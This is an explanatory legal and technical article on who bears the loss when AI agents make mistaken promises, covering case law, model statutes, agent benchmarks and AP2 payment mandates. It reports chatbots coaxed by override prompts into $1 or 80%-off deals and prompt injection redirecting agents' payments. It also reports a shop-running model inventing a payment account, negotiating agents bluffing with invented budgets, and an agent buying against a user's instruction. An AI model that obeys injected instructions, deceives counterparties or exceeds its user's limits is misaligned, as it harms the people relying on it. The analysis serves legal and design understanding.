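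The EU had also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025. A person who has lost only money must therefore rely mostly on national law.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It does not create a new claim. If Ana's mother sued in California, neither the hotel nor the company that built its agent could avoid liability by arguing that the agent had invented the pickup on its own.

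Both could still argue that they owed her no duty, that they had taken reasonable care, or that somebody else was more to blame. The law also lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They cannot use the defence that the AI acted by itself, but they may still have a defence if nobody could have foreseen that an AI agent would do what it did. Courts will have to distinguish between these arguments, which sound similar.

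AB 316 also applies to people who use AI. If the cloud company sued Alice in California, she could not defend herself by arguing that her assistant had hacked it on its own. She would have to show that she had been careful, and her instruction to ask first would be her best evidence.

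## Whether the other side may rely on a mistaken promise

If a hotel's AI agent offers a room for $1, few people would make the hotel honour the offer. If the agent quotes $120 for a $190 room, as in version A, most would side with the guest. The hotel meant neither price, but a guest should see that $1 is a mistake and has no reason to doubt $120. People disagree about offers in between, such as 60% off, and about deals in which no human on either side saw the offer.

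Those who favour the guest argue that the hotel chose the software and can test it. Those who favour the hotel reply that Ana would get a discount nobody meant to give, and that other guests would pay for it.

Under contract law, people must usually keep a bargain they made by mistake, unless the other side knew about the mistake or, in some countries, should have known. In the Singapore case about laser printers, the shop's website listed them at 66 Singapore dollars instead of 3,854. The buyers ordered more than 1,600, and the courts found that they knew the price was wrong. This rule requires a person who could have noticed the mistake, and there may be no such person when two programs make a deal.

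### Trades at 250 times the market price

Five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange, which means constantly offering to buy and sell so that other people can trade. Its market-making program used prices from other exchanges.

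On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders for ether, and over the next six days the existing orders ran down. The shortage distorted the exchange's calculations, so its software flagged two traders who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

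That price came from the software of B2C2, a trading firm. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written almost all of the software, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case the exchange had too few orders to base a price on. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms said completed orders were irreversible. Quoine answered that the two traders had bought by mistake, so their contracts with B2C2 were invalid. It had also posted a statement that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this was not part of users' contracts because they had not had enough notice of it.

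In Singapore, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term. A court can also set a contract aside if that side should have known of the mistake but didn't, and also acted unconscionably. The judges in the B2C2 case had to decide whose knowledge counted, because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They decided that he did not. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The majority also thought that the traders' mistake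 was to assume that the exchange would work properly, and that they were not mistaken about the price, since the software had bought at the best price available, as designed.

Jonathan Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He found the answer easy because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have undone the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen realised afterwards. In their view, both sides had chosen to trade without a final check and had to accept the result.

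The majority's rule makes sense for an exchange, where a program can resell what it has bought within minutes. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin elsewhere before Quoine reversed the trades. Professional traders can also agree in advance when to cancel an extreme trade. Hotel guests have no such agreement, and a mistaken room rate does not lead to further sales, so Mance's approach suits them better.

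### Offers that nobody wrote

The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had typed the number 10, so a court could ask him why. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

In version A, the hotel made the mistake, so the majority would ask what Ana's side knew. She did not read the offer, and the people who built her assistant had never heard of this hotel. If only their knowledge counted, the hotel would be bound even to a $1 room that her assistant had accepted, unless she learned of the error before the booking or had set up the assistant to search for errors. Yet the assistant might have written in its reasoning, before booking, that the price was "probably a mistake". The majority did not need to consider this possibility, because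 B2C2's software could not recognise a mistake.

Mance's test does not require a court to find a programmer, but the answer would often be less obvious for an airport pickup than it was for Boonen. Mance could compare 10 bitcoin with a market price that every trader could look up. An airport pickup has no such price, and some hotels include one for free. Mance also asked whether the computers had suffered some fundamental error, and a language model that invents a pickup may be working as it normally does. A court could still ask whether a reasonable guest would have known that the hotel did not mean the offer.

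*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes inferring an AI agent's intention from its behavior, and points out that courts already do this with people. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a Virginia farmer said he had been joking when he agreed in writing to sell his farm. The court made him sell because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously. On this account, if a hotel's AI agent makes what looks like a serious offer, it can have the legal effect of one, and the hotel is responsible for it.

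A summary of the proposal by Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, lists five factors for a court to consider:

- how far the agent went beyond what a person told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where it was in use, including whether it dealt with vulnerable people

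Lee and colleagues note that no court has adopted these factors as a legal test. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) make a related proposal to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional actor, using signs such as purpose and foresight. They argue that this depends on how developers design the system.

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a piece of server software while the researchers introduced faults such as missing files and blocked permissions. In 50 attempts, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the other, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. They reached a deal every time, and the contracts included terms that weren't in their instructions. They also bluffed, for instance by inventing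 limits on their budgets.

The negotiations show that unplanned terms can arise in ordinary bargaining without a malfunction. But the article doesn't report how often the agents added terms or bluffed, and the negotiations were simulations with no real money. An AI coding tool designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human direction.

The proposal is more useful for deciding whether the hotel made an offer than whether Ana may rely on it. An agent's persistence towards a goal does not show that a guest should have doubted a 60% discount. Gervais and Nay would hold a business to its agent's promise when the other side reasonably relied on it, so a court would still have to decide whether the reliance was reasonable. Their approach could help in the case where Ana's assistant noted a probable mistake and booked anyway. A court that infers an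 agent's intention from its behaviour could infer its knowledge in the same way, and treat Ana as if she had noticed the mistake herself.

### American rules on mistakes

US courts can release someone from a contract based on a mistake even if the other side didn't know about the mistake. Stern and Greenwood describe the conditions that section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts sets. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and make the contract materially worse for the person who made the mistake, and that person must not bear the risk of it. Also, either the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

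California's Supreme Court applied the last condition in Donovan v. RRL Corp. (2001). A newspaper had advertised a used Jaguar at $25,995 when the dealer wanted $37,995. The buyer did not know of the error, and the dealer had not checked the advertisement. The court still released the dealer, which had paid $35,000 for the car and would have lost about $9,000.

The hotel in version A could cite this case, because $120 is 37% below its rate and the Jaguar was only 32% below the intended price. But losing $210 is hardly unconscionable. The hotel may also bear the risk, because it let a language model quote prices knowing that such models sometimes invent things, which is harder to excuse than a one-off typing error in a newspaper.

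Ana would struggle to use section 153 to get out of her non-refundable room in version B. The hotel had no reason to know about her instructions, and a $500 hotel bill is not unconscionable. Her chances would improve if the assistant had revealed the mistake to the hotel. In Stern and Greenwood's Paris example, the assistant might leave the French hotel a note saying that the guest is coming for a conference in Texas.

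Section 10 of UETA, the model statute on electronic transactions, has its own rule on errors. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Effect of change or error*, lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from what they received. A business cannot remove this right in its terms.

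Suppose Ana types "June 12" into the hotel's chat when she means July 12, and the hotel's agent books the room immediately. Under section 10, she can cancel if she notices the mistake the next day and tells the hotel. If the agent had first shown her the date and asked her to confirm it, she could not use that section to cancel. This gives businesses a good reason to add a confirmation step.

The rule does not cover the main mistakes in either version. In version A, the hotel's software made the error, and the hotel is not an individual. In version B, Ana gave the correct instruction and her assistant got it wrong. UETA's official comments limit the right to human errors and leave a program's errors to the ordinary law of mistake.

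Stern and Greenwood read the section more generously, suggesting that customers could reverse a purchase if their shopping assistant gave them no way to prevent or correct its mistake. This reading would help Ana, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "an error made by the individual". It would also make the hotel bear the loss caused by the design of an assistant it did not choose.

Another part of section 10 is more likely to help with bookings between two programs. If the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. For example, hotels and users of AI assistants could agree that every booking will include the user's conditions and that the hotel's system will check them. If Ana's booking said "refundable only" and the hotel's system skipped the check, she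 could cancel.

### The Model Law's rule on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL's Model Law has a rule for mistakes by the software itself. Article 8 is optional, so a country can adopt the rest of the law without it. The other side may not rely on an automated system's action if two conditions are met:

1. The party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

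According to UNCITRAL's guide, a business that uses an automated system normally bears the risk of the system's output, but article 8 softens that principle. Article 8 covers programming errors, outside interference, and AI systems that work as designed but produce something surprising. It can also apply to a single term, so a court could strike out a promise of free accommodation for life and leave the rest of a guest's booking in place.

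The $1 room would probably meet both conditions. The $120 rate would fail the second, because it would have given Ana no reason to suspect a mistake. Ana would also fail the second condition in version B. She could not have expected a non-refundable booking after asking for a refundable room, but the hotel did not know what she had asked for.

AI models are known for making things up, which affects both conditions, in opposite directions. A hotel that knows this should expect some false promises, which makes the first condition harder to meet. But guests know it too, so the hotel can argue that they should have been suspicious. It would be fairer to look at the particular promise. The hotel may have expected small errors in its prices but not a room for $1, and a guest who knows that AI makes mistakes still cannot tell that a price of $120 is wrong.

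The parties can agree on a different rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could use, although the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft. If the parties have not agreed on a rule, article 8 is a sensible one for AI agents because it does not depend on finding a programmer who foresaw the mistake.

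### Customers who coax a promise out of a bot

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told the dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe SUV for $1, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer never sold him the car, and no court ruled on the exchange.

He would almost certainly have lost. He wrote the words of acceptance himself, so he could not have believed the dealer meant them. The same fact would defeat a claim based on apparent authority. Both conditions of article 8 would be met as well.

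A British case from early 2026 is closer. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the owner of an online shop wrote on Reddit that a customer had persuaded the shop's chatbot to give him 25% off, then bargained it up to 80%. Honouring the discount would have cost the owner thousands of pounds, and when he tried to cancel the order, the customer threatened to sue. The owner, whose account is the only one, later said that he had given a refund, so the dispute seems to have ended without a judgment.

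The customer can argue that a business invites trust when it gives a chatbot the company's branding and an official customer-service role. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article about the dispute, suggests that a customer would not then think to check the chatbot's answers. This argument is convincing for the initial 25% discount, because shops often give such discounts and there is nothing wrong with asking for one. It is much weaker for the 80% discount, especially if the customer had spent the conversation pressuring the chatbot. If a court found that the customer knew the discount was a mistake, it would normally cancel the whole sale rather than rewrite the deal at 25%.

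Bargaining hard is different from exploiting a mistake. Some shops want customers to haggle with their software. Fortune (2024) reported on a mattress seller that used a negotiating chatbot called Nibble. When a customer told it to ignore its instructions and sell him a mattress for £500, it refused and made a counter-offer. Nibble's co-founder said nobody else had tricked it either. A customer who gets 15% off from such a chatbot should be able to keep the discount, because the shop set the chatbot up to negotiate.

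AI assistants may soon do much of the coaxing. If Ana's assistant falsely tells the hotel that she cannot pay more than $100, and the hotel's agent lowers the price because of that statement, the hotel might be able to cancel the deal. Gervais and Nay note that principals are generally responsible for misrepresentations their legal agents make within their authority. If the same rule applied to software, Ana could not keep the discount by explaining that she never told the assistant to lie.

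### How often AI agents get terms wrong

In Project Vend, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with real customers and real money. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it let some of them claim discounts after the sale. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. When someone pointed out that nearly all of its customers were getting the employee discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

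In a second phase, newer models ran the shop and Anthropic added another AI agent as a manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager still approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Because this was only one shop and its customers enjoyed testing it, the results cannot show how often an ordinary business would have such problems.

In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulation, from November 2025, 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents, for example with fake awards or hidden instructions. Hidden instructions led three of the models tested to send all their payments to the dishonest businesses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, resisted every attack. Most models also favoured the first offer to arrive over a better one. A business that hides instructions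 in its offer should not be able to hold Ana to the resulting purchase, because it caused the mistake.

Tests of customer service come closer to measuring mistaken promises. In 2024, Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, published τ-bench. The test gives an AI agent a company's policy and access to the company's records, then has it deal with simulated customers who want refunds, exchanges or different flights. The agent passes a task if the records end up as the policy requires. GPT-4o, one of the best models then available, passed fewer than half of the tasks. When it tried each shopping task eight times, it passed all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

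Scores then rose quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 91.9% of the shopping tasks and 99.3% of the telecoms tasks in a later version of the test. Agents did much worse with longer policies. In March, Sierra's τ-Knowledge tested agents on a bank's customer service, with about 700 documents to search, and the best result was about 25%. Stronger models have come out since, so a good agent can probably do better than this now.

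An agent can fail a task without making a mistaken promise, for example by refusing a refund that the customer should have had. In one airline task, the policy did not allow changes to the cheapest tickets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade the customer to a better cabin first and then change the flight. The test counted this as a failure, although the policy's wording allowed it. An airline might dislike the result, but it would have a weak case for taking the new ticket back.

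None of these tests measures how often agents in ordinary use make promises that their deployers did not intend. They suggest that the rate depends heavily on the model, how hard customers push and how long the policy is. A hotel with one page of booking rules can expect far fewer errors than an airline with hundreds of pages of fare conditions.

### A hundred mistaken promises

Suppose an online shop's AI agent has 10,000 conversations a month, and in 1% of them it promises a $50 credit that the shop never meant to give. The agent then makes 100 mistaken promises a month, worth $5,000 in total. Assume that all 100 customers bought something because of the promise and are $50 worse off if the shop refuses to give the credit. Ten of them coaxed the agent into making the promise and knew it was a mistake. The other 90 had no reason to doubt it.

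| Rule | The shop bears | The customers bear |
|---|---|---|
| Every promise binds the shop | $5,000 | Nothing |
| The shop escapes if the customer knew or should have known (article 8, or Mance's test) | $4,500 | $500 |
| Only the programmer's knowledge counts (the Quoine majority), and customers' AI assistants did the coaxing unprompted | $5,000 | Nothing |
| Negligence, if the shop was careless | $4,500 | $500 |
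| Negligence, if the shop took reasonable care | Nothing | $5,000 |
| Nobody may rely on an AI agent's promise | Nothing | $5,000 |

Section 10 of UETA would not change who pays, because the shop's software made the errors. Under section 153, the 90 innocent customers would probably keep their credits, since having to pay a customer $50 is not unconscionable. The last row applies the broadest reading of the Hangzhou court's remark that a model's answers are uncertain.

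It can still be reasonable to believe an agent that makes mistakes in 1% of conversations. Suppose the shop does have a $50 credit, which the agent correctly offers in 500 conversations besides the 100 in which it offers a credit by mistake. Any one of those 600 offers then has about an 83% chance of being correct. But if the shop never gives 80% off, every offer of 80% off is a mistake, no matter how reliable the agent is in general. Customers should therefore consider how plausible the offer is, not just how often AI agents make mistakes.

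A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" does not help the 600 customers work out which 100 offers are false. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* similarly argues that invented policies look just like real ones when they come through a company's own support channel.

For the shop, the same 1% makes mistakes almost certain over 10,000 conversations. The shop can spread the $5,000 cost over all of them at 50 cents each. To decide who should bear an unforeseeable loss, IMDA's group suggested considering who benefits from an AI agent and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent. Here the loss is foreseeable and the shop gets much of the benefit, so it should pay the 90 innocent customers.

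Having to honour its agent's promises also gives the shop a reason to prevent mistakes. A check that costs $1,000 a month and stops 80 of the 100 mistakes would prevent $4,000 of losses. A shop that has to honour the promises would buy the check, but one that can disown them has much less reason to. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, the same check would prevent only $400 of losses, and the shop would do better to pay the few customers who were misled than to buy it.

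## What records can prove a commitment and its breach

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the user set.

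The retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token. Many websites issue these tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. The user may have approved the token weeks earlier, and it still works on a day when the user only wants to browse. The retailer cannot see the instruction not to buy, which stays in the provider's system.

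Luitel lists five conditions for holding someone accountable:

1. A verifiable record ties together the user's account, the agent at a particular time, and the task.
2. The task has its own limits.
3. Investigators can link the different companies' records of the transaction.
4. Someone checks the limits before each action.
5. Any later change to a record is detectable.

For the shirt, the limits might be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and give no other agent the power to buy. The provider would sign these limits and attach a random reference number, which every company involved would keep in its own records. At checkout, the retailer would check the limits and refuse the sale. The user would get a short receipt showing that the agent had tried to buy a shirt without permission.

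Much simpler evidence can win a case. Jake Moffatt, for example, showed the tribunal a screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot's answer. But screenshots are easy to fake, and when two programs make a deal, there may be no human to take one.

### Signatures and delegation records

A digital signature lets people check who approved a document and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software uses the document and the private key to produce the signature, which anyone can then test against the document and the public key. If someone changes an amount in the document from $120 to $190, the test fails, and only a person with the private key can make a new signature that passes.

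If the hotel in version A signs its offer of $120 a night, it cannot plausibly claim later that Ana's assistant invented the price. But the signature shows only that someone with the hotel's signing key signed the offer, not that anyone at the hotel read it, and a thief with the key could have signed it too. UETA, the model statute on electronic transactions, allows any kind of proof of whose act a record was, including evidence of how well a security procedure works, so a court could consider how carefully the hotel protected its key.

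A delegation record is a signed statement of what a user allowed an AI agent to do, within what limits and until when. In version B, Ana's record might allow her assistant to book one refundable room for three nights, spend up to $500 and act until midnight. If the hotel received this record with a booking for a non-refundable room, it would know that the assistant didn't have permission to make that booking. The expiry time stops the assistant, or someone who stole the record, from using an old permission for a new trip.

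The delegation record protects Ana against the hotel only if the hotel receives and checks it. If the record stays with her provider, it may help her sue the provider, but she is in the same position with the hotel as the user who never wanted the shirt.

### A log of Ana's booking

Some disputes depend on the order of events, such as whether the hotel raised its price before or after Ana's assistant accepted. A tamper-evident log can help to prove this. Each entry has a short code, called a hash, which software calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. In symbols:

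h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Here H is the hash function, entry(i) is the text of an entry and h(i) is its hash. A toy version that can be worked out by hand takes one number from each entry, adds seven times the previous hash, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so its calculation uses zero instead.

| Entry in version A | Number used | Original hash | Hash if the offer becomes $190 |
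|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana's assistant asks for three nights | 3 | 003 | 003 |
| 2. The hotel's agent offers $120 a night | 120 | 141 | 211 |
| 3. Ana's assistant accepts, for two guests | 2 | 989 | 479 |
| 4. The hotel charges $570 | 570 | 493 | 923 |

The hash of the offer is 7 × 3 + 120 = 141. If the hotel later changes the offer to $190, that hash becomes 211, and every hash after it changes too. Anyone who kept the original final hash, 493, can recalculate the hashes from the log, get 923 and know that somebody altered it. If they kept all four hashes, they can also see that the changes begin with the offer.

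The toy function is easy to cheat. The hotel could change the number of guests from 2 to 512, which would bring the hash of the third entry back to 989 and the final hash back to 493. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts that have the same SHA-256 hash.

If the hotel held the only copy of the log, it could still change the price, recalculate every later hash and produce a log with no visible fault. Ana's assistant can prevent this by saving the final hash, which takes only 32 bytes, when it makes the booking. A company called Surety used an older solution: from 1995 it published a weekly hash of its customers' records in the New York Times classifieds, so a forger would have had to alter printed newspapers all over the country.

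Even an extra space changes a record's hash, which could make a genuine record look forged. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol for buying through AI agents, therefore requires companies to put the data into one standard layout before hashing it.

A hash cannot show that an entry was never made. If the hotel's software records prices but not promises of airport pickups, the log will pass every integrity check even though the promise to collect Ana's mother is missing.

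### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signatures, limits and hashes to control what AI agents buy. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, as Google explained in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Version 0.2 came out on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. It added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away, and was still the documented version in late August.

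AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires an agent to have two signed permissions, called mandates. The checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant, covers what the agent buys. The payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment, covers how the agent pays.

A user who is present approves the final purchase directly, but one who is away approves "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes open and closed as two stages in the life of the same mandate.

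| Record | Main contents | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The items, the price and the merchant's other terms | The merchant |
| Open checkout mandate | The items and merchants the user allows, and the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves |
| Open payment mandate | Limits on the amount, payee, card and dates, and the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves |
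| Closed checkout mandate | The merchant's signed checkout and its hash | The agent, or the user or provider if the user is present |
| Closed payment mandate | The exact amount, payee and card, and the hash of the checkout | The agent, or the user or provider if the user is present |
| Receipts | Whether the purchase and the payment succeeded, and the hash of the closed mandate | The merchant for the purchase, its payment processor for the payment |

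AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* contains a sample purchase of limited-edition gold sneakers. The user permits the agent to buy one pair from one shop for up to $200 within an hour. The agent signs for a $199 pair 19 seconds later. The shop's signed checkout includes its 30-day return policy.

The design assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions on a web page from taking over an agent, so it treats every language model as a possible attacker. Users approve mandates on a screen that no language model controls, and ordinary code checks the limits. These checks should prevent a hijacked agent from spending $2,000 on sneakers, though it might still choose a bad pair.

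In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hash of the merchant's checkout and checks that both mandates refer to it. The investigator also verifies the signatures, tests the purchase against the user's limits and matches each receipt to its mandate. If everything fits, the mandates are evidence of what the user and each company saw. A card network could then compare the purchase with the customer's complaint. AP2 does not specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone can obtain them later.

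In the shirt example, the user would not have signed a mandate to buy, so a retailer following AP2 would have refused the order. But a retailer can still accept orders through its ordinary website, where an agent that controls the user's browser and uses a card saved in the browser might not need a mandate.

### Ana's bookings under the protocol

AP2 would help Ana most with the room rate in version A. The hotel would have signed a checkout for $360, and the payment mandate would be for the same amount. If the hotel tried to charge $570, the payment processor should notice the mismatch. If the hotel later charged her card separately at the front desk, Ana would at least have the hotel's signature on the lower price.

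The result could be different if the hotel's agent quoted $120 in a chat and the booking system then produced a signed checkout at $190. If Ana's assistant accepted without noticing, the signed records would support the hotel, and Ana would need the chat to prove the earlier promise. A $450 limit in her open payment mandate would stop the $570 purchase automatically.

The airport pickup would appear in the signed checkout only if the hotel's system put it there. AP2 leaves the contents of a checkout to other standards, so it doesn't require a merchant to include everything its agent promised.

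In version B, the standard limits would stop an assistant from spending more than $500, but none of them covers refunds. If the hotel listed its refundable and non-refundable rooms as separate products, Ana's assistant could get around this by naming only the refundable one in the mandate. It would have to find that product before she approved the mandate and left.

Companies can also add new kinds of limit, such as "refundable only". If a merchant's software does not recognise a limit, the merchant must treat the purchase as failing it, and can ask the user to approve the purchase directly. This is a sensible default because Ana would then see the words "non-refundable" before she paid. Asking for approval would be less convenient, so a provider that wants quick purchases may leave out limits that few merchants recognise.

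If Ana's mandate mentioned only the hotel and the $500, the evidence would favour the hotel, which could show that she had allowed a purchase of this size from this business. To claim against the provider, she would have to rely on her original instruction.

The provider may also have signed the mandate. AP2 allows this once the user has approved on the provider's own screen, so that each user doesn't need a separate digital credential. The hotel can reasonably trust that signature, but in a dispute between Ana and the provider, it is one side's statement of what the other agreed to. A signature from Ana's own device or bank would be better evidence.

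### Mastercard's scheme and shared budgets

Mastercard announced a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, on March 5, 2026. It links the customer's identity, instructions and the outcome of the purchase in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, said that everyone needs facts if something goes wrong.

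The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that Mastercard designed the scheme to work with AP2 and other agent systems. Customers, merchants and card issuers can consult the record. AP2 keeps the details of the purchase separate from the payment until a dispute arises, and its specification lists the shopping agent and various companies as possible sources of the mandates, but not the user. Mastercard's approach could therefore save Ana from asking her provider for evidence against itself, though neither scheme would change the terms of a non-refundable booking.

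Neither kind of record easily shows whether a purchase exceeds a budget. Suppose Ana lets her assistant spend $1,000 a month, and it has already paid a hotel $900 that month when it tries to buy a $200 flight. The airline sees a valid signature and a purchase well below $1,000. It can detect the overspending only if someone has kept a running total.

EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, has proposed "Intent Services" to store this kind of information where several companies can consult it. EMVCo invited comments on an early draft of the framework until September 30, 2026, according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026). Later work may add ways to identify the AI agent and to tell a bank that software made the purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* predicts that disputes will require evidence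 of what the customer told the agent, how long the permission lasted and whether the purchase was within its limits. A shared service could supply the last two, but it would also give whoever runs it a detailed history of the customer's shopping.

### Identifiers for agents

A signature is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent made it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot, an identifier that other people could use to look up information about the system. This would help when a company runs one model for 1,000 hotels, because Ana could identify the copy that quoted her price.

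*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and colleagues, also proposes connecting agents to the people behind them. It proposes tools for undoing agents' actions and for making agents' promises enforceable, for instance through payments held in escrow.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, focuses on permission. It proposes extending OAuth and a related login standard, so that websites would not need a completely new system. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token connects them and limits what the agent may do. The paper also proposes translating a user's ordinary language into rules that a computer can enforce and an auditor can inspect. In the shirt example, the delegation token could allow searching but forbid buying, whereas an old token allows both.

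These are mostly designs, and they leave the legal questions open. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can prove that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anybody validly granted its authority. If a hotel employee secretly set up a booking agent with the hotel's credentials, every token might be valid and the hotel could still argue that it never authorised the agent.

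### Escrow and automatic refunds

Records can also trigger payments without a court. Suppose the hotel put $60 in escrow when its agent promised the airport pickup. The hotel would get the money back if the pickup took place; otherwise, the money would go to Ana's mother. She would not need a contract with the hotel, because the escrow's rules would determine the payment.

Somebody would still have to decide whether the pickup took place. The driver's app might record a car at the airport at noon while Ana's mother waited at another terminal. Automatic payment works best when both sides trust an outside source of facts. From 2017 to 2019, for example, the insurer AXA offered a product called Fizzy, which paid passengers automatically if flight data showed that their flight was more than two hours late.

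The room rate in version A would suit an automatic refund. Software could compare the signed price of $360 with the charge of $570 and return $210. Paying a penalty automatically would be riskier. If the hotel's agent agreed to pay $1,000 for a missed $60 pickup, an English court might find the penalty out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in the pickup and refuse to enforce it. But an automatic system would already have paid it, and the hotel would have to sue to get it back.

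### NIST's work on identity and permission

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on AI agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. In it, NIST looks for ways to verify what an agent may do and whom it acts for, and to keep records that others can check. NIST was still reviewing comments in August, according to Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), another edition of Luitel's article.

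The project's first stage would cover agents that work inside an organisation, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. It would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, although NIST might deal with agents for the public later. The hotel's own agent might therefore benefit when it uses the hotel's internal systems, but the first stage would not cover the exchange between Ana's assistant and the hotel.

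The AI AGENT Act would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority and for keeping auditable records. Luitel criticizes the bill for not expressly requiring a chain of evidence across all the companies involved. Even if each company kept a perfect log, the user in the shirt example might still be unable to connect those logs.

### From a wish to a set of limits

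AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price are easy to turn into limits, but "close to the main stage" is harder because the agent might interpret it as the first 20 rows when the user meant the first five.

The signed mandate would prove that the user approved a list of 20 rows, but not that row 20 is close to the stage or that the user understood the list. AP2 requires an agent that will buy in the user's absence to tell the user how it has interpreted the request. But its standard fields do not include the user's original words, so the mandate alone might not reveal an error in translating them. Luitel's proposal is better here because the provider would keep the original request alongside the limits, and the user would approve the translation of the request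 into limits before the agent started.

A program can also misread the price limit in a signed mandate. AP2's documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, and its sneaker example correctly uses 20000 for $200. But a shorter example gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend $20,000, and the user's signature on the mandate would still be valid.

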